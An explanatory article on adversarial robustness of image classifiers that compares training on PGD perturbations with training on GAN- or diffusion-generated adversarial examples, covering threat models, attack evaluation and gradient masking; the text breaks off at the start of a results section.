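# Training Robust Classifiers on Generated Adversarial Examples or on PGD Perturbations

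## Adversarial examples, attack budgets and generative models

Adversarial training makes a machine-learning classifier harder to fool by training it on inputs built to make it fail, each paired with its correct label. Most research concerns image classifiers and draws these inputs from two main sources. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes a real training image and changes its pixels slightly, in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. A generative model, a network trained to produce new images resembling its training data, can make inputs that are not small changes to any existing image. Since about 2018 researchers have disagreed over which source gives the more robust classifier, and since about 2021 many have combined the two.

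### From a classifier to an adversarial example

An image classifier is a function f that takes an image x, represented as a list of pixel values, and returns one of k labels. For MNIST, a standard collection of small grey-scale pictures of handwritten digits, x has 784 values between 0 (blank) and 1 (full ink), and there are ten labels. The network computes a probability for each label, and f returns the most probable label. These probabilities depend on the network's parameters θ, the numbers that training adjusts. A loss function L(θ, x, y) measures how bad the output is for an image x whose correct label is y. The usual choice is cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability the network gives to y. It is close to zero when that probability is near 1 and grows without limit as the probability falls towards 0.

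Training uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the parameters θ, which lists how fast the loss rises as each parameter increases. Moving each parameter slightly against the gradient lowers the loss, and training repeats this step over many images. An attacker can instead hold θ fixed and compute the gradient with respect to the image x, which shows whether more or less ink at each pixel would raise the loss.

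In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) turned this into a one-step attack. They added the perturbation η = ε · sign(∇ₓL) to each image, which moves every pixel up or down by ε, depending on the sign of its gradient. On MNIST with ε = 0.25, a shallow linear classifier then mislabelled 99.9% of the test images. A deeper network mislabelled 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its wrong answers. People can still read these digits because nearly every MNIST pixel is either ink or no ink, and a shift of a quarter of the pixel range does not turn one into the other. An adversarial example is an input, usually built on purpose, that a classifier gets wrong although people can clearly see what it is.

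According to Goodfellow and colleagues, such small changes are enough because their effects add up across pixels. A linear classifier computes a score w·x, where w is a list of weights, one per pixel. If every pixel moves by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the score changes by εmn, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixels. The change in the score therefore grows with n, while the largest change to any one pixel stays at ε. For a 784-pixel digit and ε = 0.25, the score changes by 196m. Random noise of the same size changes the score much less because its positive and negative contributions mostly cancel. Deep networks are not linear, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave linearly enough to be vulnerable in the same way.

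### The norm ball and the wider set

An attacker who could change an image without limit might replace a 7 with a picture of a 1, and the output "1" would then be correct. Researchers therefore state a threat model, the set of inputs that they assume an attacker can use. The commonest is the norm ball around an image x:

S(x) = { x′ : ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε }

The ε-ball around an input x is the set of all inputs within a fixed distance ε of x, where ε is the attack budget. Under the ℓ∞ norm, the distance is the largest change to any pixel value. Under the ℓ2 norm, it is the square root of the sum of the squared changes. Projected gradient descent (PGD) searches the ball by repeatedly taking a small step that raises the loss, then projecting the result back onto the ball.

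On CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, the usual budgets (ε) are 8/255 in ℓ∞ and 128/255, about 0.50, in ℓ2. These budgets allow quite different perturbations, so a robustness figure means little without its norm and ε. Changing all 3,072 colour values of an image by 8/255 uses the full ℓ∞ budget but produces an ℓ2 distance of about 1.74, more than three times the ℓ2 budget. Changing a single value by 0.50 stays within the ℓ2 budget but is 16 times the ℓ∞ budget.

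The ball is a rough stand-in for "looks the same to a person", as its users have known. *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks* (Mądry, Makelov and colleagues, 2017) adopted the ℓ∞ ball as a natural starting point and left fuller notions of perceptual similarity to later research. *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (Song, Shu and colleagues, 2018) did not confine adversarial examples to a ball at all. In its example, an attacker limited to perturbations can put stickers on an existing stop sign, but a determined one might manufacture a new sign, with a different typeface or size, that every driver recognises but the classifier does not.

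Song and colleagues put the two threat models side by side in symbols. Let O be the set of images that people can recognise, and let o(x) be the label that people give to x. They call o an oracle, since it stands for the truth about each image. Let T be a set of test images inside O. The perturbation-based adversarial examples are then

A_p = { x ∈ O : there is an x′ ∈ T with ‖x − x′‖ ≤ ε and f(x′) = o(x′) = o(x) ≠ f(x) }

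In words, x lies within ε of some test image x′ that the classifier labels correctly, people give both images the same label, and the classifier gets x wrong. The unrestricted adversarial examples are

A_u = { x ∈ O : o(x) ≠ f(x) }

which is every recognisable image on which the classifier and people disagree.

A_p is a subset of A_u because any x in A_p belongs to O and satisfies o(x) ≠ f(x), which are the only conditions for belonging to A_u. The reverse does not hold, since a misclassified 7 in handwriting unlike any in the test set belongs to A_u but lies outside every ball. The same is true of many mistakes on ordinary photographs, because the definition of A_u does not require an attacker.

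Within a small ball, a researcher can give x the label of its neighbour x′, assuming that so slight a change cannot turn a 7 into a 1. Without that restriction, there is no neighbour to copy from, so a person has to label the image. Song and colleagues showed each generated image to five paid annotators and took the majority vote, a method that gave the known label for 99.6% of real MNIST digits. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (Brown, Carlini and colleagues, 2018) proposed a stricter rule for a public contest in which attackers could submit any picture of a bird or a bicycle. An attack would count only if all the human judges agreed on what the picture showed.

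Papers differ in what they mean by "unrestricted". In *AT-GAN*, Wang, He and colleagues (2019) attributed to Song and colleagues a narrower definition, with a distance limit on the generator's input, and called their own examples "non-constrained" to distinguish them. The original definition of A_u has no such limit, so it covers the examples from both papers.

### How a generative model makes an image

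Song and colleagues needed a supply of recognisable images that were not in any dataset, and they took it from a generative adversarial network, or GAN. A GAN consists of two networks that train against each other. The generator g turns a vector of random numbers z into an image g(z). The discriminator d takes an image, real or generated, and outputs a number between 0 and 1, an estimate of the probability that the image is real. In the original version both networks train on one quantity, where E stands for an average over images:

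V(g, d) = E[log d(x)] + E[log(1 − d(g(z)))]

The first average is over real images x and the second is over random vectors z. Updates to the discriminator raise V by increasing its outputs for real images and lowering them for generated ones. Updates to the generator lower V by making it produce images that the discriminator rates as real. *Mathematical Programming in Machine Learning and Artificial Intelligence* (2026) explains that the ideal game reaches a balance when generated images have the same distribution as real ones and the discriminator outputs one half for every image. With actual neural networks, training is not guaranteed to reach this balance, and a generator's output only approximates the set of realistic images.

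The "adversarial" in "generative adversarial network" (GAN) refers to the contest between the generator and the discriminator. An ordinary GAN is trained to produce realistic images, so its images are adversarial examples only by accident.

The vector z is the latent code, and the space of all such vectors is the latent space. After training, the generator works without the discriminator and turns any code into a complete image in a single step. *NIPS 2016 Tutorial* (Goodfellow, 2017) contrasts this with models that build up a sample one value at a time. A class-conditional generator g(z, y) takes a label as well as a code, so g(z, 7) should be a seven for every z, while the code determines features such as slant and stroke thickness. Song and colleagues used AC-GAN, which adds an auxiliary classifier during training to penalise the generator when an image does not match its intended label.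 They pointed out that if such a generator were perfect, its outputs would make up all of O, and one could in principle list every member of A_u by finding all the codes and labels for which f(g(z, y)) ≠ y.

As Lai, Song and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Principles of Diffusion Models*, a diffusion model learns to reverse a process that gradually adds noise to real images until only noise remains. It makes a new image by starting from pure noise and removing the noise over many steps, which is slower than a GAN's single pass. According to *Memorization and Generalization in Generative Models* (2026), the leading image generators now use this method.

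### Four uses of a generator

Papers describe quite different things as generating adversarial examples with a GAN or as improving robustness with generated data. Suppose a classifier correctly labels a particular handwritten 7 from the MNIST test set, and someone wants either to fool it with a 7 or to train it to withstand such attempts.

A generator can produce a bounded perturbation of that same image. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) describes AdvGAN, a generator that takes an image, here the 7, and outputs a pattern of changes to add to it. One term of its training loss pushes the classifier towards a wrong label such as 1, another, from a discriminator, keeps the altered image looking like a real digit, and a third penalises large changes. In the paper's MNIST experiments, no pixel changed by more than 0.3. The result is the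 same 7 with faint marks on it, which is a member of A_p produced by the generator instead of PGD.

Latent search, the method of Song and colleagues, starts from a random code z instead of a test image and keeps the generator's weights fixed. The initial image, g(z, 7), is a new seven. The search adjusts z until the classifier outputs 1, though the image may not remain a seven. If it does, it will usually be far from every image in the test set and so belong only to A_u.

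An attacker can also alter the generator instead of the code. For AT-GAN, Wang, He and colleagues copied the weights of a trained class-conditional generator and trained the copy further. The added training rewards misclassification and penalises any departure from the image that the original generator makes from the same code. If this training succeeds, almost any code with the label 7 produces a seven that the classifier gets wrong, so the attacker doesn't have to search for a code that works. AT-GAN and AdvGAN are both learned attackers, networks trained to output adversarial examples in one pass, but only AdvGAN needs an existing image.

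In the remaining use, the generator plays no part in the attack. Gowal, Rebuffi and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Robustness using Generated Data*, trained generative models only on the original training set and used their samples to enlarge it. For the digit, this would mean many more ordinary sevens, most of which the classifier already gets right. PGD then perturbs each of them within its norm ball, just as it perturbs the scanned ones, so the threat model doesn't change. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, did the same with a newer diffusion model. In their CIFAR-10 runs with a million generated images, each pass over 50,000 training images used 15,000 real ones and 35,000 generated ones.

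### Measuring the result

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that a classifier labels correctly. Robust accuracy is the share that it still labels correctly under a stated attack. The usual attack for norm balls is AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks that is also the main test behind the public leaderboard RobustBench. The largest CIFAR-10 model of Wang, Pang and colleagues had a clean accuracy of 93.25% and a robust accuracy of 70.69% under AutoAttack with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. Robust accuracy measured this way is an upper bound on accuracy against all perturbations in the ball, because the attack may miss adversarial examples that a better one would find.

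Attack success rate is the share of attempts in which an attack achieves its aim, so it depends on what counts as an attempt. If the attempts are the test images that the classifier gets right before the attack, the rate follows from the accuracies before and after it. A fall from 93.25% to 70.69% means that AutoAttack succeeded on about 24% of those images. The rate is calculated differently for unrestricted attacks. Song and colleagues attacked an MNIST classifier that came with a mathematical proof that no change of up to 0.1 per pixel could succeed on more than 5.8% of the images. Every image in their experiment fooled the classifier by construction, and their reported success rate of 88.8% is the share of images in which annotators saw the intended digit. As Song and colleagues noted, this result does not contradict the proof, because their images lie outside the balls it covers.

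The literature contains three main positions on how to train a robust classifier. Mądry and colleagues train on PGD examples, arguing that a low loss at the worst point of a norm ball rules out every attack inside it. In *Robustness and Generalization via Generative Adversarial Training*, Poursaeed, Jiang and colleagues (2021) train on clean images together with images from StyleGAN, a high-resolution GAN, whose latent variables they alter to fool the classifier without a norm bound on the change to the image. They hold that training against one narrow kind of change leaves a classifier open to others. Wang, Pang and colleagues keep PGD as the attack and use a diffusion model only to generate more images to perturb. Huang, Chen and Lin still described this method as the state of the art in adversarial training in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (February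 2026).

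## The case for PGD training

In 2017, most proposed defences against adversarial examples targeted specific known attacks, and it was unclear which other attacks they would stop. Mądry and colleagues instead started by defining the set of inputs an attacker may use. They specified what a classifier would have to achieve on that whole set, then looked for a way to train one to do so.

### The min-max objective

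Ordinary training minimises the average loss on the images as they are. Mądry and colleagues replace each image's loss with the highest loss anywhere in its norm ball S(x):

min_θ ρ(θ), where ρ(θ) = E[ max_{x′ ∈ S(x)} L(θ, x′, y) ]

The inner maximisation, inside the brackets, is the attacker's problem of finding the allowed input with the highest loss while the parameters θ are held fixed. The minimisation over θ is the trainer's problem. Objectives of this form go back to the statistician Abraham Wald.

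A cross-entropy loss below ln 2, about 0.69, means that the network gives the correct label a probability above one half, so the classifier returns that label. If the highest loss in the ball around an image is below this threshold, the ball contains no adversarial example, and no current or future attack can succeed within it.

The objective also applies to earlier work. The one-step attack of Goodfellow and colleagues solves the inner maximisation on the assumption that the loss is linear across the ball, so training on one-step examples solves a simplified version of the same problem.

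### The algorithm

PGD training approximates the inner maximisation with several small steps. For each image x with label y in a training batch, it does the following:

1. Choose a random starting point x⁰ in the ball around x.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and move every pixel by a step α in the direction of the gradient's sign.
3. Project the result back onto the ball. For the ℓ∞ norm, this means resetting any pixel that has moved more than ε from its original value to the nearest allowed value.
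4. After a fixed number of rounds of steps 2 and 3, keep the resulting image fixed, pair it with the label y, and update the parameters θ to lower the loss on it.

In symbols, one round of steps 2 and 3 is

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π_{S(x)}( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

where Π_{S(x)} is the projection. The search starts again at every update because the parameters have changed and the old worst point may no longer be the worst. Each image also gets a new random start whenever training returns to it, so Mądry and colleagues saw no benefit in running several starts within one update.

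A two-pixel image shows the arithmetic. The input is (a, b) = (0.5, 0.4), and its true class is positive. The classifier computes the score 2a − b and answers "positive" when the score is above zero. In this example, ε is 0.25 and α is 0.1, and the search starts at the input for simplicity. The loss rises as the score falls, so each step lowers a and raises b.

| Stage | a | b | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
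| Start | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| After step 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.30 |
| After step 2 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| Step 3, before projection | 0.20 | 0.70 | −0.30 |
| Step 3, after projection | 0.25 | 0.65 | −0.15 |

In the ball, a can range from 0.25 to 0.75 and b from 0.15 to 0.65, so the projection moves both values back to their limits. The final point has the lowest allowed a and the highest allowed b, so −0.15 is the lowest score in the ball. A single step of 0.25 would have reached the same corner, because the gradient of a linear score is the same everywhere. In a neural network the gradient changes along the way, so a single large step can overshoot.

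The weight update then uses the point (0.25, 0.65). With the two-class form of cross-entropy and a learning rate of 1, the weights change from (2, −1) to about (2.13, −0.65). The lowest score in the ball rises from −0.15 to 0.11, so the classifier now classifies every point in the ball correctly. An ordinary update, computed at the unmodified input, gives weights of about (2.18, −0.86) and a lowest score of −0.01, which leaves a small part of the ball misclassified.

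### Why the worst input supplies the weight update

The worst point in the ball depends on θ, so it moves when the weights change. The algorithm ignores this and treats the point as fixed. The usual justification is Danskin's theorem, a result from 1967. Let φ(θ) be the highest loss in the ball around one image. Suppose that the loss has a gradient in θ that varies continuously, and that the highest loss occurs at a single point x\*. Then

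∇φ(θ) = ∇_θ L(θ, x\*, y)

so the gradient at the worst point is also the gradient of the worst-case loss. In the two-pixel example this is easy to see. A small change to the weights 2 and −1 leaves the same corner as the worst point, so near those weights the worst-case loss simply is the loss at that corner.

Neural networks do not meet these conditions. Many contain ReLU units, which output zero for any negative input and so have a kink at zero, where the gradient jumps. Mądry and colleagues considered this harmless because training almost never lands exactly on a kink. They also acknowledged that PGD finds only local maxima, so they applied the theorem to the smaller region in which the local maximum is the highest point. The update then at least lowers the loss on a real adversarial example. This argument is weaker if PGD stops well short of a maximum. Liang, Liang and colleagues (2023)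 write in *Optimization and Optimizers for Adversarial Robustness* that a poor solution to the inner problem can make the weight update misleading, and that in practice people generally stop the search early.

The requirement of a single worst point caused more trouble. In an appendix, Mądry and colleagues derived a corollary that when several points tie for worst, moving the weights against the gradient at any one of them lowers the worst-case loss. *Finding Actual Descent Directions for Adversarial Training* (Latorre, Krawczuk and colleagues, 2023) gave a counterexample in which such a move raises the worst-case loss at any learning rate. Suppose that two perturbed versions of an image tie for the highest loss, and that the gradients of their losses with respect to two weights are (1, 0) and (−2, 1). A move along (−1, 0), against the gradient at the first version, lowers its loss at a rate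 of 1 but raises the other loss at a rate of 2, so the maximum rises. A move along (−1, −3) would lower both.

*Extreme Miscalibration and the Illusion of Adversarial Robustness* (2024) describes Latorre and colleagues' remedy, which combines the gradients from several adversarial examples of the same image. On CIFAR-10, they found that robustness rose faster early in training with this method than with PGD. Yet PGD training still did better on networks with ReLU units and batch normalisation, a common rescaling layer, and they wrote that current theory could not explain why. Some theoretical work, such as *On the Escaping Efficiency of Distributed Adversarial Training Algorithms* (2025), avoids the difficulty by assuming a unique worst perturbation, since without one the robust loss may not be smooth enough for its analysis.

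The loss is also an imperfect measure of classification error. Suppose that at one point in the ball a three-class network gives the correct label a probability of 0.40 and each wrong label 0.30. The network classifies this point correctly, with a loss of 0.92. At another point it gives the correct label 0.45 and one wrong label 0.55, so it misclassifies the point even though the loss is only 0.80. A perfect search for the highest loss would return the first point and miss the adversarial example. *Adversarial Training Should Be Cast as a Non-Zero-Sum Game* (2023) starts from classification error instead and derives a training problem in which the attacker and the classifier optimise different quantities. The mismatch does not affect images whose highest loss is below 0.69, but training has already succeeded on those images.

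Danskin's theorem therefore motivates PGD training but does not prove that it works. *Adversarial Robustness Against the Union of Multiple Perturbation Models* (2019) similarly says that the theorem does not strictly apply, but that PGD training works well in practice, at least against the kind of perturbation used in training.

### The evidence that PGD finds strong attacks

A neural network's loss can have many local maxima inside a ball, and PGD might have stopped at a low one. To test this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD 20 times from random points around the same image. The loss rose quickly and levelled off at similar values each time. They then ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of a few MNIST and CIFAR-10 images. The final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers, on both ordinary and PGD-trained networks. The end points were about as far apart as random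 points in the ball, and the loss dipped along the line between any two of them, so the runs had found many separate maxima of nearly equal height.

They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD, and therefore that a network robust to PGD would be robust to all such attacks. They compared the idea to cryptography, where a system counts as secure if no attacker with realistic computing power can break it. They conceded that isolated, much higher maxima could exist, but the restarts showed that gradient methods rarely find them.

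Their CIFAR-10 results support using a strong inner search. They trained the same large network in three ways and attacked each version with ε = 8/255.

| Training images | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under the one-step attack | Accuracy under 20-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unmodified | 95.2% | 32.7% | 3.5% |
| One-step examples | 90.3% | 95.1% | 0.0% |
| PGD examples (7 steps) | 87.3% | 56.1% | 45.8% |

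A network trained on one-step adversarial examples was more accurate on images attacked in one step than on clean ones, but it failed completely against PGD. One-step attacks generate such a limited set of perturbations that the network had learned to recognise them. The PGD-trained network kept some accuracy against every attack in the comparison, although Mądry and colleagues called the result "still far from satisfactory".

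PGD training worked much better on MNIST. With ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of size 0.01, the PGD-trained network classified 98.8% of clean images correctly. It scored 93.2% against 40-step PGD and 89.3% against the hardest test, 100 steps with 20 random restarts. The same architecture trained on unmodified digits fell from 99.2% to 6.4% under a one-step attack.

The MNIST network was small enough to inspect. Its first layer used only three of its 32 filters, and each set pixel values below a threshold to zero, which removes small changes to blank pixels. When Mądry and colleagues built such filters into a network by hand, without adversarial training, PGD fooled it on every test image. Thresholding suits images of ink on blank paper, which may be part of why the CIFAR-10 figures are so much lower.

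### An exact claim, with labels included

A norm ball lets researchers make robustness claims that others can try to refute. A complete claim includes the norm, the perturbation budget, the accuracy and what the attacker knows. Anyone can disprove it by finding enough misclassified inputs inside the stated balls, without having to argue that those inputs are fair. Mądry and colleagues published their code and invited others to attack their networks.

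Each perturbed image keeps the label of its original, so a hundred passes over the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images produce five million labelled images without any annotators. Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2020), in *RobustBench*, describe the standard budgets as ones at which the true label should stay the same. Larger budgets can make the original label wrong. When pixel values run from 0 to 1, an attacker who may change each by more than 0.5 can turn any picture into a uniform grey. Mądry and colleagues pointed out that an earlier paper had reported 70% accuracy at ε = 0.7, which no classifier can achieve against a competent attack. The paper had tested only with the one-step method.

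### Gradient masking

That impossible 70% is an example of a wider problem. PGD follows the gradient, so it fails to find nearby adversarial examples if the gradient doesn't lead towards them. The classifier then looks robust when it isn't, which is called gradient masking. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) examined nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a major machine-learning conference, all of which claimed robustness against attackers with full access to the network. Seven of them relied on gradient masking. New attacks defeated six of the seven completely and the other partially, within each paper's own threat model.

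One defence, thermometer encoding, replaced every pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that 0.66 became 1111110000. The encoding jumps between levels and is flat elsewhere, so it has no useful gradient. Combined with adversarial training, it had a reported accuracy of 80% on CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031. Athalye and colleagues attacked this defence by using the real encoding to compute the network's output and a smooth approximation to compute the gradient. Accuracy fell to 30%, well below that of PGD training without the encoding. The adversarial training had used a weak attack, and the network had learned to resist only that attack.

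The original results had contained a warning. Adversarial examples made on a different network cut the accuracy to 67%, whereas the direct attack left it at 80%. An attacker who can see the whole network should do at least as well as one who cannot. Athalye and colleagues list other signs of masking:

- a one-step attack beats a multi-step one
- random sampling finds adversarial examples that gradient attacks miss
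- accuracy stays above zero when the attacker may change the image without limit

PGD training passed all of these checks, and its accuracy on CIFAR-10 held at 47%. The other defence that survived had weaker claims and was also a form of adversarial training.

Two of the seven defences that relied on masking, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, used a generative model to make each incoming image more realistic before classifying it. The new attacks reduced PixelDefend's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 9%, from a claimed 46%, and adding PixelDefend to a PGD-trained network did not make the network more robust. Supporters of PGD training can fairly cite these results, though both defences used generators to clean images, not to make training examples.

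Athalye and colleagues concluded that a defence needs testing against adaptive attacks, which are designed after the defence is complete and with full knowledge of it. A defender has to show that no attack can succeed, because a single successful attack refutes the defence.

### A standard test

Designing a new attack for every defence takes skill and makes results hard to compare. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack as a minimum test with no settings to tune. They traced many failures of ordinary PGD to its fixed step size and to cross-entropy. When a network is extremely confident, the cross-entropy gradient becomes so small that the computer rounds it to zero. A designer can cause this by multiplying all the network's raw class scores by a large constant, without changing any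 of its answers.

AutoAttack runs four attacks in turn and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds. The first two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls. One uses cross-entropy, and the other uses the gap between the correct class's score and a rival's, divided by a measure of the spread among the top scores, so that multiplying every score by a constant does not change the loss. The third, FAB, looks for the smallest change that alters the answer. The fourth, Square Attack, uses random search instead of gradients, so gradient masking does not stop it.

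Croce and Hein applied AutoAttack to 49 published models without random components. In all but one case, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original papers reported, by more than 10 percentage points for 13 models and more than 30 for eight. One MNIST defence fell from 64.25% to zero. The models of Mądry and colleagues lost little, falling from 47.04% to 44.04% on CIFAR-10 and from 89.62% to 88.50% on MNIST. The most robust defences in the study were mostly variations on adversarial training, except on MNIST, where the best model had been trained so that its robustness could be proved.

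RobustBench turned this test into a public leaderboard with fixed budgets. Croce and colleagues excluded classifiers that have zero gradients, contain random components or run an optimisation loop for each input, because these tend to defeat standard attacks without being much more robust. They also added a warning when Square Attack lowers accuracy by more than 0.2 percentage points beyond the gradient-based attacks. One model with a published accuracy of 52.4% scored 18.50% under AutoAttack and triggered the warning. Thirty restarts of Square Attack then lowered its accuracy to 7.40%.

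AutoAttack can still miss adversarial examples in models that comply with the rules. Liang and colleagues ran two of its component attacks for longer than usual on 88 CIFAR-10 images and found that the default limit often stopped the search before it reached its best result. Despite its known weaknesses, a shared test lets researchers rank methods, and PGD training has ranked well. The best entries on the norm-ball leaderboards in 2021 were variants of it. In February 2026 Huang and colleagues wrote that competitive models on RobustBench still relied on adversarial training. *VanillaBench* (2026) calls RobustBench the most widely used leaderboard of its kind, but finds that the most robust models are still substantially less accurate on clean images than ordinary models.

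### What its supporters concede

PGD training takes a lot of computation. Each PGD step needs one forward and one backward pass through the network, and so does the weight update. With seven steps, as in the original CIFAR-10 experiments, each update takes about eight times as much computation as in ordinary training. With the 40 steps used for MNIST, it takes 41 times as much. The recipe that Huang and colleagues follow uses ten steps. PGD training also needs large networks. Mądry and colleagues found that very small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every image, although ordinary training of the same networks worked.

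The guarantee in the objective also holds only if the loss is low. On CIFAR-10, the original network still failed on more than half of the attacked images, so there was no guarantee for most of the test set. For the remaining images, surviving an attack is evidence of robustness but doesn't prove it.

The guarantee covers only perturbations inside the ball used in training. Mądry and colleagues described a guarantee against "any adversary" in their 2017 preprint, but in the abstract of the version published in 2018 they refer to "a well-defined class of adversaries". The narrower wording fits their results better, because the accuracy of their MNIST network dropped sharply once perturbations were allowed to go slightly above the 0.3 limit used in training. Athalye and colleagues noted that training only on ℓ∞ examples gives limited protection under other distance measures. Liang and colleagues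 found that attacks with different norms and losses produce visibly different patterns of change, some spread over the image and some concentrated in a few pixels, and warned that a network may resist only the patterns it was trained on.

Croce and colleagues call robustness to small norm-bounded changes necessary but not sufficient, and caution that a good score on their leaderboard does not guarantee safety in real use. On this view, a classifier that fails inside the ball is not robust, so the ball is the right place to start. The newly made stop sign in an unfamiliar typeface lies outside the ball, and PGD training does not guarantee that the classifier will recognize it.

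## The case for training on generated images

The newly made stop sign is one of a very large number of inputs that people recognise but that lie outside every norm ball. Supporters of generated training images argue that attackers can use any of these inputs and that PGD-trained classifiers fail on many of them. They conclude that training should cover every realistic input that the classifier gets wrong.

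### Attackers without a starting image

PGD training assumes that the attacker starts with a correctly classified image and may alter it only slightly. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) looks for real attackers with these limits and describes several who have more freedom. Someone illegally streaming a pay-per-view boxing match must keep it watchable, but viewers will tolerate heavy cropping or a recording of a television screen. Spammers who hide an advertisement in an image create the picture from scratch. Someone barred by a face-recognition system can wear any disguise that guards would mistake for an ordinary face, and a malware author can write any program that still does its damage.

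Gilmer and colleagues could not find a compelling case where an attacker needed an undetectable change. Subtlety would often help, but an attacker whose subtle change failed could make a bigger one or start from a different input. They also considered norms a poor measure of subtlety. Shifting an image sideways by one pixel is barely visible, but for most images it is a large change in any of the usual norms.

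Poursaeed and colleagues applied a similar argument to training. Small pixel changes do not alter the objects, viewpoint or colours of a scene, so they expected a classifier trained on such changes to remain vulnerable to other kinds. A trainer could add rotations, recolourings and other hand-designed attacks, but the classifier might still fail on a kind of change that nobody thought to include. A generative model could avoid this problem, because a perfect one could produce every realistic image.

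Some of Gilmer and colleagues' objections apply to every kind of elaborate attack. An attacker who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can knock the sign over or cover it with a bag, and the car has to handle missing signs anyway. The same objection applies to the specially manufactured sign that Song and colleagues imagined. Spam and malware are more realistic examples, since their makers already build new inputs to get past classifiers.

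### A contest with no norm ball

Brown and colleagues designed their bird-or-bicycle contest around this wider threat model. The announcement, *Introducing the Unrestricted Adversarial Examples Challenge* (Brown and Olsson, 2018), lists photography, 3D rendering, image editing and generative models among the methods open to attackers.

Under the rules that Brown and colleagues proposed, a defending model could answer "bird", "bicycle" or "abstain". It could abstain on at most 20% of a private set of clean images, but on any number of attack images. A single confident mistake on an unambiguous picture would break it. Attackers would have the model's code and weights. The first defence to survive for 90 days would win half the prize money. Every week the organisers would publish the attack images they had received, and each new defence would have to withstand all the earlier attack images.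 Defenders could therefore train on the growing collection while attackers searched the new models for further mistakes.

Brown and colleagues first ran a warm-up with three fixed attacks: small ℓ∞ changes, small ℓ2 changes, and rotations and shifts. On their scoreboard, an ordinary network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, correctly classified 92.2% of the rotated and shifted images but only 1.6% of those with small ℓ∞ changes. In December 2019 Chongli Qin and Jonathan Uesato submitted an adversarially trained model that scored 100% on all three attacks. The organisers wrote in a status note, which the software catalogue Ecosyste.ms dates to April 2020, that they were checking this entry and preparing the full contest. They last updated the project's code in September 2020, and its public page still lists the contest as in preparation.

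The perfect score therefore applies only to the fixed attacks. Brown and colleagues planned an open contest because they had expected many defences to fit those attacks and fail on others. The rules also let defenders choose their method. A model that recognised unusual inputs and abstained on them could have won without training on any generated image, so the case for a wider threat model is not enough to settle how to train.

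### Latent search on an AC-GAN

The attack by Song and colleagues gave the argument its first substantial experimental support. Suppose again that the attacker wants a 7 that the classifier f labels as a 1. The search starts from a random latent code z⁰ and changes the code z by gradient descent. Song and colleagues minimised a loss with three terms:

ℒ = ℒ₀ + λ₁ℒ₁ + λ₂ℒ₂

- ℒ₀ = −log f(1 | g(z, 7)), which is small when the classifier gives the image a high probability of being a 1.
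- ℒ₁ = (1/m) Σᵢ max(|zᵢ − zᵢ⁰| − ε, 0), where m is the number of entries in the code. It penalises every entry that moves more than ε from its random starting value.
- ℒ₂ = −log c(7 | g(z, 7)), where c is the auxiliary classifier trained with the GAN. It is small when c still recognises a 7.

λ₁ and λ₂ weight the last two terms. In ℒ₁, ε limits changes to the code instead of the pixels, and the search may exceed this limit but incurs a penalty for doing so. For example, with the MNIST settings ε = 0.1 and λ₁ = 50, the search might move one entry of a two-entry code by 0.35 and the other by 0.08. The excesses are then 0.25 and 0, their average is 0.125, and the penalty is 6.25. If the same move raises the classifier's probability for "1" from 0.01 to 0.99, ℒ₀ falls by only about 4.6. The total loss has risen, so gradient descent would tend towards a smaller move. Real codes have many more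 entries, so each entry contributes less to the penalty.

Song and colleagues included ℒ₁ for variety. Without it, the search might arrive at the same image of each class from every starting code. The third term, ℒ₂, should keep the image a 7 if the auxiliary classifier and the target classifier make different mistakes. But in the MNIST experiments λ₂ was zero, so the loss included no check on the label, and the search relied on the generator to produce sevens near the starting code. Both λ₁ and λ₂ were 100 for the other two datasets.

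The search runs for a fixed number of steps, between 100 and 500 depending on the experiment, and then checks the classifier's output. If the output is not "1", the search restarts from another random code.

Song and colleagues explained the method's success by extending the linear argument of Goodfellow and colleagues from pixels to codes. If the classifier's score for g(z, y) is roughly linear in z, small changes to every entry of z add up to a change in score that grows with m. They also gave a reason why the image should usually remain a 7 during the search. For random linear functions with independent, bounded weights, they proved a bound on the average change in the outputs that is lower when there are fewer inputs. A generator has fewer inputs than a classifier because it takes a short code rather than a long list of pixels. This suggests that the generator is more stable, and that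 the classifier is more likely to be wrong when the two disagree about the label. Trained networks are neither linear nor random, and Song and colleagues acknowledged that their assumptions were strong.

A second version of the attack adds a small pixel perturbation to the generated image:

g(z, y) + ε_attack · tanh(τ)

Here τ has one entry per pixel value, and the search adjusts it together with z. Because tanh lies between −1 and 1, no pixel value changes by more than ε_attack, which was 0.3 on MNIST and 0.03 on the other datasets. Ordinary perturbation attacks are close to a special case of this version, in which the generator is a list of test images, the code is a position in the list, and an infinite penalty for changing the code leaves only the pixel perturbation.

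### Success against PGD-trained classifiers

Song and colleagues attacked the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues and two networks they had trained themselves with PGD. One of these two read house numbers from SVHN, a set of street photographs, and the other classified celebrity faces in CelebA as female or male. The percentages for latent search are the share of images in which annotators saw the intended class.

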